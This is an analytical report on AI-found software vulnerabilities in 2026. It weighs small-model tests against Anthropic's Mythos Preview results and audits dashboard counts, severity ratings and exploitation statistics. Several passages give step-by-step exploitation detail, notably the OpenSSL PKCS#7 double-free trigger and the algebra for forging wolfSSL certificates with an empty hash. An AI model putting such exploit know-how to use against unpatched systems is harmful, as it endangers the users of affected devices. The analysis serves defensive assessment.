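The best-known challenge is Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, whose main conclusion is that the system around the model matters more than the model. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which found the OpenSSL flaws of January 2026 and sells its own system for finding vulnerabilities, so he gains if customers believe this. But he published the full transcripts, so others can check his results.

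Fort's team took the faulty function from FreeBSD, explained that it handles data from the network, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess its security. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight found the overflow. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

OpenBSD's flaw was much harder. One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, explained the whole chain of errors and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 got part of the way. DeepSeek R1 considered whether the numbers could wrap around but dismissed the possibility, and Qwen3 32B called the code "robust".

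Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Fort added a test that matters more than either of these. Chase Brower, a reader, had pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort's team then ran most of the models on both versions, usually three times each:

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | False alarms on the fixed code | OpenBSD flaw |
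|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Full explanation |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Called the code safe |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Missed |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Missed |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Partial explanation |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Saw the crash, dismissed its cause |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Saw the crash, missed its cause |

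The models in the table raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs on the fixed code. The usual reason given was that a negative length could pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

"Eight out of eight" therefore loses most of its meaning. A model that called every function vulnerable would also have found the FreeBSD flaw each time, and three of the models behaved that way in this test. GPT-OSS-120b is the clear exception, because it told the two versions apart in every run. It also solved the OpenBSD case, although it failed a separate test in which Fort gave it harmless Java code that looks vulnerable. Three runs per model is also a small sample.

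Fort writes that his team gave the small models the right function, often with hints such as a suggestion to consider wrap-around, and that their scores are an upper limit on how they would do in an unaided search. He doesn't claim that they could have done what Mythos Preview did. He also told them which defences were missing and asked how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned sensibly, but none found the method Mythos Preview had used to get around the limited space, and his team did not test the alternatives they proposed.

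### Finding the place in a large codebase

The usual objection to Fort's test is that it skipped the hard part, which is finding where to look. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a Hacker News thread started by dominicq, one commenter wrote that Mythos had searched a whole continent for gold, while Fort had pointed his models at a particular acre. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that the models were told which code to look at and what kinds of bug to consider.

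The objection is sound, but the contrast is less sharp than it seems, because Anthropic's set-up also narrowed the search by starting each copy of Mythos Preview on one file. Fort argues that any good system does this, and that a cheap model can then read all the code, while an expensive one has to be limited to the places most likely to contain flaws.

This argument depends on how many false alarms the models raise. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a model wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It will raise about 500 false alarms along with the real one. The small models in Fort's test wrongly flagged far more than 5%, although a repaired function that closely resembles a broken one is an unusually difficult case. Mythos Preview did much of the work of sorting through its alarms by running the program and watching for a crash, which Fort's models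 had no means of doing. A test that gave small models the same tools, but not the flaw's location, would be more informative than either side's evidence so far.

AISLE reports in *System Over Model* that its scanner, nano-analyzer, repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, using models as small as GPT-OSS-20b. The flaw was already public when AISLE ran these tests, so the developers knew what the scanner should find, as noperator did with the Kerberos flaw in ksmbd. AISLE has released the scanner for anyone to use.

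In an outside test described in *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files from the relevant part of FreeBSD, using two open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but clearbluejar qualified that result after a second run. Fort had reproduced the find with a different small model, GPT-5.4 nano, for under $100. The 50 files contain much more code than one function, but a person still chose which part of FreeBSD to search.

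A comparison that Anthropic ran on about 1,000 other open-source projects shows more clearly how much the model itself matters. Each model made one attempt from each of roughly 7,000 starting points, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, which neither of the other models reached. Anthropic graded its own models, and it ran no such comparison on OpenBSD, FFmpeg or FreeBSD.

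This fits Fort's view that cheaper models are closer to Mythos Preview in finding flaws than in exploiting them. He adds that defenders seldom need exploits. The FreeBSD case makes that less convincing, because the attempt to write an exploit revealed how dangerous the flaw was.

The better evidence for AISLE's approach is the flaws it found on its own. AISLE says that FreeBSD published three security advisories based on its finds and three credited to Anthropic in the same release cycle, and that Anthropic had not reported any of AISLE's three. A competitor using much cheaper models was therefore able to find real, previously unknown flaws in the same operating system, though the equal number of advisories doesn't mean the flaws were equally severe.

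## Anthropic's count of flaws across open-source software

The flaws that Anthropic described in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD were fewer than 1% of those it said its models had found. Outsiders have had to judge the rest mostly from totals, which Anthropic began publishing in February 2026. These totals count different things, from a model's unchecked reports to flaws that developers have fixed.

### The 500 flaws of February 2026

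When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it announced that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. Anthropic had put the model in a virtual machine with the latest versions of the projects, ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers. It gave the model no instructions on how to use these tools and no harness for finding vulnerabilities. Because the model could run the fuzzers, conventional fuzzing may have uncovered some of the flaws.

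The Hacker News (2026) reports that the team focused on memory corruption, which a sanitizer can confirm. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff or outside researchers validated every flaw. Most of the 500 were therefore probably real, but not necessarily severe.

Anthropic named only three of the affected projects: Ghostscript (which processes PostScript and PDF files), OpenSC (smart cards) and CGIF (which writes GIF images). Two weeks later, *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Malcolm, 2026) identified a fix for each. None of the three flaws appeared to have a CVE, and only CGIF had released a version containing its fix. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed about how significant the flaws were, and whether the other 500 or so also lacked CVEs.

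The fixes show that the three flaws were real. The missing CVEs are weaker evidence, since some projects rarely request them, but their absence means that only Anthropic's own assessment supports the "high-severity" label. By November 2026, Anthropic had published no identifiers for flaws in Ghostscript or CGIF. It had published one for an OpenSC flaw, which was rated low and may not be the flaw announced in February.

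### What the May 2026 figures measure

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results of those scans as of 22 May:

| Stage | Findings | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | Mythos Preview |
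| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Reviewed, out of the 6,202 | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| Real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) | The reviewers |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those reviewed) | The reviewers |

Reviewers found that 90.6% of the bugs the model reported as serious were real, and that 62.4% were both real and serious. Another 493 were real but only medium or low in severity, and 165 weren't real bugs. The model therefore exaggerated the severity of a real bug about three times as often as it reported one that didn't exist. It made the same kind of mistake in curl.

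Neither percentage measures whether a flaw was new, or whether the maintainers would agree that it was serious. The model's 16,817 medium- and low-severity findings are almost untested. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reports that reviewers had confirmed 1,726 findings of all severities by the same date. If 1,587 of those came from the model's high and critical group, only about 139 came from the other 16,817. The total of 23,019 is therefore best read as a count of possible flaws.

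Anthropic also projected that the scans would yield nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws, even if the model found nothing more. The projection applies the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings, which gives about 3,870. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of these, so more than two-thirds were still unreviewed.

The projection is reliable only if the 4,450 unreviewed findings resembled the reviewed ones, and Anthropic didn't pick the reviewed ones at random. It says it gives priority to critical and high findings, but the announcement doesn't explain how it chose among the 6,202. If it sent reviewers the most alarming or best-supported cases first, the remaining ones would be weaker. If reviewers upheld only 40% of those, the total would be about 2,870, which is still a very large number of serious flaws.

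A larger claim has been checked less. Anthropic wrote that it and its Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in important software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Companies know their own code and have little reason to exaggerate its flaws. But outsiders can't check the total, because Anthropic and its partners withheld most of the details to keep attackers from using them.

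### The dashboard in November 2026

Anthropic launched a public dashboard with the May announcement and has updated it since. In the table below, the May figures come from Anthropic and eWeek. The November figures come from Anthropic and cover all the Claude models in the programme.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
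| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 6,009 of them, which Anthropic describes as a true-positive rate of 94.2%. A finding counts as a true positive if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Maintainers may decline to fix a bug because it falls outside the project's threat model or because the faulty code isn't normally reachable. Anthropic counts such bugs because the firms judge each finding before the maintainers see it.

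Curl's maintainers agreed that 41 of 45 findings were real problems, a share close to the dashboard's rate, but they accepted only five as vulnerabilities. The share of real vulnerabilities is probably higher in other projects, because curl is stricter and more thoroughly examined than most. Still, under this definition, the true-positive rate could exceed 90% even if most findings were ordinary bugs.

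Maintainers already knew about some of the flaws Anthropic found. Mraz records in OpenSSL's June advisory that Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported two flaws in mid-April that others had reported in March. Anthropic's published list also includes CVE-2026-5295 and CVE-2026-5448, two memory errors in the encryption library wolfSSL. The project's release notes, reproduced in Solar Designer's *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (2026), credit both to researchers at the Korea Institute of Energy Technology.

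wolfSSL fixed CVE-2026-5295 on 8 April. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-JS5D1Z2X · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), the maintainers received Anthropic's report on 28 May. Anthropic lists a second CVE, CVE-2026-6678, for the same finding, so Claude may have found a part of the error that the first fix left in place.

Anthropic sent maintainers 5,087 reports, 1,862 of them after outside firms had reviewed the findings. It sent the other 3,225 directly, sometimes because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and warns that these may contain false positives. The 5,087 reports are therefore not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed findings, more than 4,000 of which are not in the reported total. Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report everything they confirm, though some of the 4,000 may have turned out to be duplicates.

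Anthropic also counted some bugs more than once. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the totals for all reports to maintainers, direct reports, and reports that maintainers had acknowledged were lower on 2 November than on 2 October. Anthropic had stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated others, along with some it had withdrawn. The page doesn't state how far each total fell. The correction makes the November figures more trustworthy, but the duplicates mean that some maintainers had received reports of the same bug more than once. The total of 37,966 suspected flaws has been checked even less and probably still contains duplicates.

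### How Claude and the reviewing firms rated the same flaws

The dashboard compares the severity that Claude gave a finding with the severity that an outside firm gave it, for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

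The two ratings were identical for 1,643 findings, or 88%. Claude's rating was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56. Its "critical" ratings were the least reliable, as the firms agreed with only 170 of 302. They lowered most of the others to "high", which can affect how quickly people install a fix.

Claude is probably less reliable than the 88% suggests. Of the findings in the table that Claude rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical. In May, the figure was 69%, even among findings that reviewers had confirmed as real. Claude may have improved since then, but the two sets of findings also differ. The table includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones. It was less likely to report a finding that a firm had downgraded to medium, so many of Claude's exaggerated ratings would be missing from the table.

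### What the maintainers said

Anthropic publishes no similar table for maintainers, so the comparison has to rely on individual entries. Some of these show all three ratings:

| Flaw | Claude | Firm | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45447, OpenSSL | High | High | High in OpenSSL's advisory, critical in Anthropic's entry |
| CVE-2026-5194, wolfSSL | Critical | None | Critical |
| CVE-2026-5466, wolfSSL | High | High | High |
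| CVE-2026-5446, wolfSSL | High | High | Medium |

The last two flaws show why maintainers sometimes agree with Claude and sometimes don't. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes CVE-2026-5466, an error in how wolfSSL checks one type of digital signature. A valid signature contains two numbers that can't be zero, but wolfSSL didn't check that they weren't, so it accepted a signature made of two zeros for any message from anyone. The harm to a program that uses this type of signature is hard to dispute.

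The medium rating from wolfSSL's maintainers seems the best of the three for CVE-2026-5446, because they knew how rarely people use the affected code. wolfSSL's code for the Korean cipher ARIA reused a value that must change with every message, which can expose the encrypted data. But ARIA works in wolfSSL only if the developer turns it on and adds a proprietary Korean library, and wolfSSL cited this as a limit on the real-world risk. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* notes that Claude found the flaw by reading the code and that nobody had yet reproduced it on a running program.

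A maintainer's rating of a flaw can differ between sources. Ten wolfSSL flaws appear in both the April release notes and Anthropic's list. Seven have the same severity in both, and the other three are rated high in the release notes but medium on Anthropic's list. At least for wolfSSL, Anthropic's list doesn't exaggerate the maintainers' ratings.

Maintainers of different projects can also rate nearly the same mistake differently. Encrypted messages often carry a tag, a short code that lets the recipient detect tampering. wolfSSL and OpenSSL both accepted messages whose tag an attacker had cut to one byte, so a forged message would pass about once in 256 tries. wolfSSL rated this error high (CVE-2026-5500), while OpenSSL rated it moderate (CVE-2026-34182), although OpenSSL's entry also covers a second way to attack the same code. A count of high-severity flaws across 680 projects therefore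 combines ratings based on different standards.

By November, Anthropic's list included 95 of the 230 CVE records issued for its findings, covering 91 separate findings. Of these 95 records, 10 were rated critical, 42 high, 35 medium and 8 low, so just over half were high or critical. The list appears to use the maintainer's rating where there is one. These ratings are better evidence of severity than the model's own, though flaws that receive CVEs are likely to be more serious than those that don't.

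About a quarter of the 95 are errors that a fuzzer looking for crashes would miss. One critical error let a stranger gain administrator access to the chat platform Rocket.Chat without logging in, and another let anyone read the database of a website built with the publishing system Ghost. These errors suggest the later searches went well beyond the memory errors Anthropic focused on in February.

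### CVE-2026-45447, an old flaw in OpenSSL

CVE-2026-45447 is in the function that OpenSSL provides for checking signatures on messages in the PKCS#7 format, which secure email uses. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl* explains how an attacker can trigger it:

1. A program that receives a signed email gives OpenSSL an object through which to read the message.
2. OpenSSL normally adds a processing layer on top of that object for each hash algorithm that the signature lists.
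3. The attacker sends a message whose list of algorithms is empty. OpenSSL has no layers to add, so it works with the program's own object.
4. When OpenSSL finishes, it frees what it assumes are its own layers. In this case it frees the program's object.
5. The program then frees the object again, as OpenSSL's documentation tells it to. This changes a number in memory that is no longer in use. If the attacker has managed to refill that memory with suitable data, OpenSSL may call a function at an address the attacker chose.

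The flaw affects every version of OpenSSL back to 1.0.2, from 2015, so it is at least 11 years old. Programs that use OpenSSL's newer CMS functions for the same job are not affected. OpenSSL warned that an attacker might be able to run code in some applications, but Anthropic's entry shows only a crash and contains no exploit. The attack message needs a valid certificate and signature details, which a fuzzer that changes bytes at random would probably damage. That may help to explain why nobody found the flaw earlier.

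According to SecurityWeek, OpenSSL's June release fixed 18 flaws. OpenSSL rated only this one high, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45447* gives it the same rating. Anthropic's entry lists the maintainer's rating as critical, one level above what OpenSSL published. Claude's original rating of high was therefore right, and the error is in Anthropic's record of the maintainer's rating.

The case also raises a question about how independent the reviews are. Calif reviewed the finding but also shared the credit for it, since OpenSSL credits Thai Duong of Calif with reporting the flaw in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic. OpenSSL's own rating removes the concern for this flaw, but most of the 6,009 confirmed findings have no published rating from a maintainer.

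### CVE-2026-5194, a forged certificate in wolfSSL

The most serious flaw Anthropic has described from these scans may be CVE-2026-5194 in wolfSSL, a library that many small and embedded devices use for encrypted connections. When a device connects to a website, the site presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority to confirm that the site is genuine. The flaw allowed an attacker to forge such a signature.

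wolfSSL checks a certificate by computing a hash, a short number that depends on the certificate's contents, and then testing whether the signature matches the hash and the certificate authority's public key. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* explains that the library chose the hashing method based on the certificate, which an attacker can write. It chose the signature test based on the authority's key, and never checked that the method and the test belonged together.

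An attacker could therefore present a certificate labelled as signed with Ed25519, a signature method that needs no separate hash, when the authority's key was for another method, ECDSA. wolfSSL then skipped the hashing and ran the ECDSA test on an empty hash, which it treated as zero.

The ECDSA test involves a hash e, a signature made of two numbers r and s, the authority's public key Q and a standard point G. Q and G are points on an elliptic curve. The arithmetic on e, r and s uses remainders after division by a fixed number n. The test accepts the signature if the x-coordinate of

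e·s⁻¹·G + r·s⁻¹·Q

is equal to r. Finding numbers that pass this test for a given hash normally requires the authority's private key. If e is zero, the first term disappears, and the attacker can proceed as follows:

1. Choose any number k and compute the point k·Q.
2. Set r to the x-coordinate of that point.
3. Set s to r·k⁻¹.

Now r·s⁻¹ equals k, so wolfSSL computes k·Q, finds that its x-coordinate is r and accepts the signature. The attacker has used only the public key, which the authority publishes. The calculation doesn't use the certificate's contents, so the attacker can write any website's name in the certificate.

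An attacker still has to direct the victim's connection to their own server, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network. The flaw affects only copies of wolfSSL built with ECDSA and at least one of two other signature types, EdDSA and ML-DSA. Anthropic says that billions of devices use wolfSSL, but the number with a vulnerable build is unknown.

wolfSSL rated the flaw critical, and OSV's *CVE-2026-5194* gives it a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3. The written descriptions are oddly mild. wolfSSL's release notes describe the effect as "reducing the security of certificate-based authentication", and the OSV record adds the condition that the attacker knows the authority's public key, which is almost always true. For an affected device, the flaw removes the protection that certificates are supposed to provide.

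Anthropic says that Mythos Preview built an exploit. The published entry includes no test program, but anyone who knows ECDSA can check the algebra. No outside firm rated this flaw, because Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported it directly to wolfSSL on 26 March 2026. The maintainers replied the same day and released a fix on 8 April.

Testing probably missed the flaw because, like other logic errors, it doesn't cause a crash. The software trusts an attacker's description of their own signature, which is a familiar type of mistake.

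The same wolfSSL release fixed 21 vulnerabilities, and the project rated ten of them high or critical. Its notes credit seven of the ten to Anthropic or to Calif working with Claude. This makes wolfSSL one of the clearest cases in which Claude found many flaws that maintainers themselves considered serious.

### VulnCheck's criticism of the dashboard

About three weeks after the dashboard launched, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, published a critical review. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, called it a meaningful first step but found that it supported much less than the announcement had claimed. Anthropic has since dealt with some of his complaints:

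| Garrity's complaint | Position in November |
|---|---|
| The FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747, Anthropic's best-known example, was missing | Anthropic now lists it |
| The dashboard showed 27 fixed findings, while the announcement mentioned 88 advisories | Anthropic now lists 95 CVE records, plus advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub |
| Anthropic gave CVEs for only 14 of the 27, though all of them had one | Anthropic has added at least one that Garrity named, for the Ghost flaw |
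| Severity ratings came without the CVSS answers behind them | Ratings are still single words such as "high" |
| Some patches were older than Anthropic's reports | Anthropic now defines "patched" as a fix that landed after its report |

The lack of CVSS answers matters most for judging severity. When Claude rates a flaw critical and a firm rates it medium, readers can't tell whether they disagreed about the attacker's access, the difficulty of the attack or the damage. However, Anthropic publishes technical descriptions once it reveals a finding, so readers can reconstruct some of the reasoning.

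The patches that predate the reports matter most for novelty. Garrity suggested that the maintainers may have found these flaws themselves or received earlier reports from other researchers. He pointed to an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's new definition should keep such cases out of the patched total, but the dates it depends on may not be exact. For CVE-2026-45447, OpenSSL records a report on 27 April, while Anthropic's entry gives 28 May as the date the maintainers received it.

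Garrity also counted ten findings that Anthropic had not disclosed by its 90-day deadline, and 168 more that would reach the deadline within a month. He thought the policy was inconsistent, since in one place Anthropic promised details after 90 days or a patch, whichever came first, and in another it described a 45-day wait after a patch. Anthropic has disclosed many more findings since then, including CVE-2026-45447 in August, but the November totals don't show how many are overdue.

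Garrity's estimate of the backlog has held up. In June he calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its suspected flaws at its pace until then. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic added about 14,900 suspected flaws to its total and reported about 3,500 to maintainers, so the number not yet reported grew from about 21,400 to 32,900. Many of these may be false alarms or duplicates, but Garrity was concerned that attackers could find the real ones first.

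### What the patches say about severity

Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of true positives. A patch is good evidence that a bug was real and that the maintainers thought it worth fixing. It is weaker evidence that the bug was a vulnerability, because maintainers also fix ordinary bugs, as they did in curl.

By November maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, or 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so this understates how many will eventually be fixed. Anthropic had sent 1,596 of them by 22 May, more than five months before the November count. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about three in five of them would still have had no known patch long after the usual 90 days. Duplicates among the 1,596 would reduce this share somewhat, and Anthropic says it probably misses patches that developers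 release without an advisory.

Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly, so the slow pace doesn't mean that most of the findings were trivial. Maintainers seem to have given priority to the serious ones. In the May figures, they had patched 14% of the reported flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical (75 of 530), but only 2% of the others (22 of 1,066). Anthropic may also have sent the serious reports earlier, which would explain part of the difference.

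Anthropic also wrote that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks on average to patch. If that average covers only the patched bugs, it would be too short, because 455 of the 530 were still unpatched. wolfSSL took 13 days to release a fix for the certificate flaw and OpenSSL took about six weeks for CVE-2026-45447, but both projects have paid developers.

Outsiders can check far fewer findings from OpenAI and Google than from Anthropic. Examples include the 22 issues that OpenAI and Trail of Bits found in curl and the roughly 20 that Google announced for Big Sleep. eWeek mentions OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which uses Codex Security to search for vulnerabilities, but gives no totals for it. Anthropic's totals are larger partly because it had six firms check its findings, so the difference doesn't show that its models are better at finding flaws.

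## AI-credited flaws compared with all others

Finders or maintainers chose to write about most of the flaws described so far, so these flaws are a poor guide to what AI typically finds. Two studies published in 2026 compared AI-credited flaws with the rest in bulk. Google's threat-intelligence analysts looked at what the flaws would let an attacker do, and VulnCheck counted how many attackers had exploited.

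### What Google measured

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. For the last eight months, it compares flaws that AI probably found with all others. The table gives the results from Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and adds a last row for the share rated neither low nor medium.

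| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High or critical risk | About 3% | About 3% |

AI-credited flaws were much more likely than other flaws to be rated medium risk instead of low, but no more likely to reach the top two levels. Rounding could hide a difference of a point or so at those levels, but nothing larger. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) wrongly reports that AI finds included significantly more high-risk flaws.

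The top levels matter most because attackers concentrate on flaws rated at those levels. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and rated 75 of them high risk, although only about 3% of disclosed flaws were high risk. Part of this pattern may come from the rating process, since an analyst who learns that a flaw has been attacked has a reason to raise its rating.

The table also implies that at least 47% of the AI finds could let an attacker run code but still received a medium or low rating. The ratings are Google's own and differ from CVSS scores. A flaw that allows code execution might still be hard for an attacker to reach, like the PKCS#12 overflow in OpenSSL.

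CVE records have no standard field for AI discovery, so Google describes these flaws only as "likely" AI discoveries. Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) report neither the number of AI finds nor the rule Google used to identify them. The number probably matters less than the rule, because even with only 100 AI finds, chance would move the 50% by about ten points either way, which is too little to explain the gap. If Google relied on public credits, its AI group consists of finds that somebody wanted to publicize.

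### Where people point the tools

Google says the difference largely reflects how research programmes use AI. According to TechRadar, the programmes direct it at critical infrastructure, core libraries, runtime environments and boundaries between privilege levels. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they do this instead of scanning software broadly.

The choice of which code to search could produce the whole gap. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of flaws in sensitive code and 15% of flaws elsewhere allow remote code execution, no matter who finds them. If 78% of AI-found flaws and 24% of other flaws are in sensitive code, then about 50% of AI-found flaws and 26% of the others will allow remote code execution, which matches Google's figures.

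A flaw's severity label also depends on how thoroughly its finder tests it. Jay Gazlay of the US agency CISA said in October 2026 that his team had used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor denial-of-service flaw into remote code execution, according to MeriTalk. The flaw hadn't changed, but the team had learned what it could do. If AI finders test their flaws this way more often than other finders do, more of their finds will be accurately labelled as severe.

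A fairer test would compare the flaws found by AI and by humans in the same program over the same period. In the cases covered in earlier sections, OpenSSL rated most of AISLE's January finds low, while wolfSSL rated several of Claude's high or critical. These cases are too few to settle the question, but they suggest that severity depends heavily on the project chosen.

### Fourteen exploited flaws out of 1,061

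Garrity (2026), in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, checked how many AI-credited flaws attackers are known to have used. He combined his own record of CVEs credited to Anthropic with the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's list of AI-assisted discoveries, for a total of 1,061 flaws. Of these, 14 (1.3%) were in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use four of the 14 against its canaries, which are vulnerable computers that it runs to observe attacks.

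Garrity compared the 1.3% with a ratio of 1.4% for all CVEs in the same half-year. He concluded that the data did not suggest AI finds were inherently more likely to be exploited, and that AI mainly increases how many flaws people can find. However, attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 AI-credited flaws by the time of the count. With a number that small, chance alone means the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

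The 14 flaws were in products that have rarely come up in the public debate about AI. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel, BeyondTrust's remote-access software, the publishing system Ghost, the file server ProFTPD and Apache ActiveMQ, among others, but not curl, OpenSSL, Firefox, SQLite or FFmpeg. Attackers seem to prefer internet-facing software that immediately gives them something useful. Content-management systems, which run websites, accounted for a third of the flaws VulnCheck added to its catalogue in the first half of 2026.

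Garrity also criticised Anthropic, writing that only 126 of its more than 23,000 findings had become published CVEs and that attackers had used just one, CVE-2026-26980 in Ghost. The drop from 23,000 to one is less damning than it sounds, because Anthropic had reported only a small share of the findings to maintainers by late May, and a catalogue organised by CVE can't include attacks on flaws that have none. One in 126 is 0.8%, but with a single case the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The list of CVEs has also grown since July.

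A low rate of attacks doesn't show that the flaws were harmless either. The rate could be low because maintainers fixed the flaws, and users installed the fixes, before attackers could exploit them.

### Why 1.3% and 0.23% measure different things

Google calculated that attackers had used 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431. VulnCheck's figure for AI-found flaws, 1.3%, is nearly six times as high, mostly because the two organisations count differently.

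| | Google, all flaws | VulnCheck, all flaws | VulnCheck, AI-credited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 141 | 495 | 14 |
| Out of | About 60,800 | About 35,000 | 1,061 |
| Rate | 0.23% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Period | January–August 2026 | January–June 2026 | Lists as of July 2026 |
| Older flaws among the exploited? | No | Yes | Possibly |

The totals of 60,800 and 35,000 are not published figures. They follow from dividing the number of exploited flaws by the rates.

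VulnCheck added about 83 exploited flaws a month to its catalogue, while Google counted about 18. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 40 newly exploited flaws in the second quarter of 2026, which is much closer to Google's pace. VulnCheck draws on many more sources than a single company's analysts. In the first half of the year, 79 sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw, and Patchstack, which specialises in securing WordPress sites, was first for 70 flaws. Only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its own canaries are in the US government's catalogue. VulnCheck's count may well be more complete, but it isn't directly comparable with Google's.

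VulnCheck calculated the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws added to the catalogue in the half-year by the number of CVEs published in the same period. But 148 of the 495 added flaws had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of an attack, according to VulnCheck's chart. The 1.4% is therefore too high as an estimate of the share of newly published flaws that attackers had used by the end of the half-year.

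VulnCheck's other figures allow a better comparison. Attackers used roughly 200 of the 35,000 CVEs published in the half-year, or about 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. Counting every flaw used within a year of publication, including some from 2025, raises the rate to at most 1.0%. At those rates, six to ten of 1,061 flaws would be exploited, and Garrity found 14. AI-found flaws may therefore be somewhat more likely to attract attackers than his comparison suggests. But if the two lists include flaws from 2025 or earlier, attackers have had longer to use them, which alone could explain the difference.

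Both rates will probably change. The median delay between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of an attack was 80 days for flaws added in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Many AI-credited flaws from that spring had been public for less than 80 days when Garrity counted.

The number of CVEs is also an unreliable measure, because it grew in 2026 for reasons that had little to do with danger. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites FIRST, which attributes the growth to AI-assisted discovery, a 449% rise in advisories on GitHub and a 3,119% rise in the CVEs that VulnCheck itself issued, many of them for older flaws that had never had a number. Numbering these old flaws lowers the exploitation rate but doesn't make anyone safer.

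### CVE-2026-1731, attacked within four days

The best-documented attack exploiting an AI-found flaw targeted BeyondTrust software that lets support staff and administrators control other computers remotely. An AI research agent from Hacktron discovered the flaw, CVE-2026-1731, in two products, Remote Support and Privileged Remote Access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent found it autonomously.

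The flaw is a command injection, which can occur when a program builds an operating system command partly from text that a user supplies. If the program doesn't remove characters that have a special meaning, an attacker can use them to end the intended command early and add their own, which the operating system then runs. The attacker didn't need to log in to exploit this flaw.

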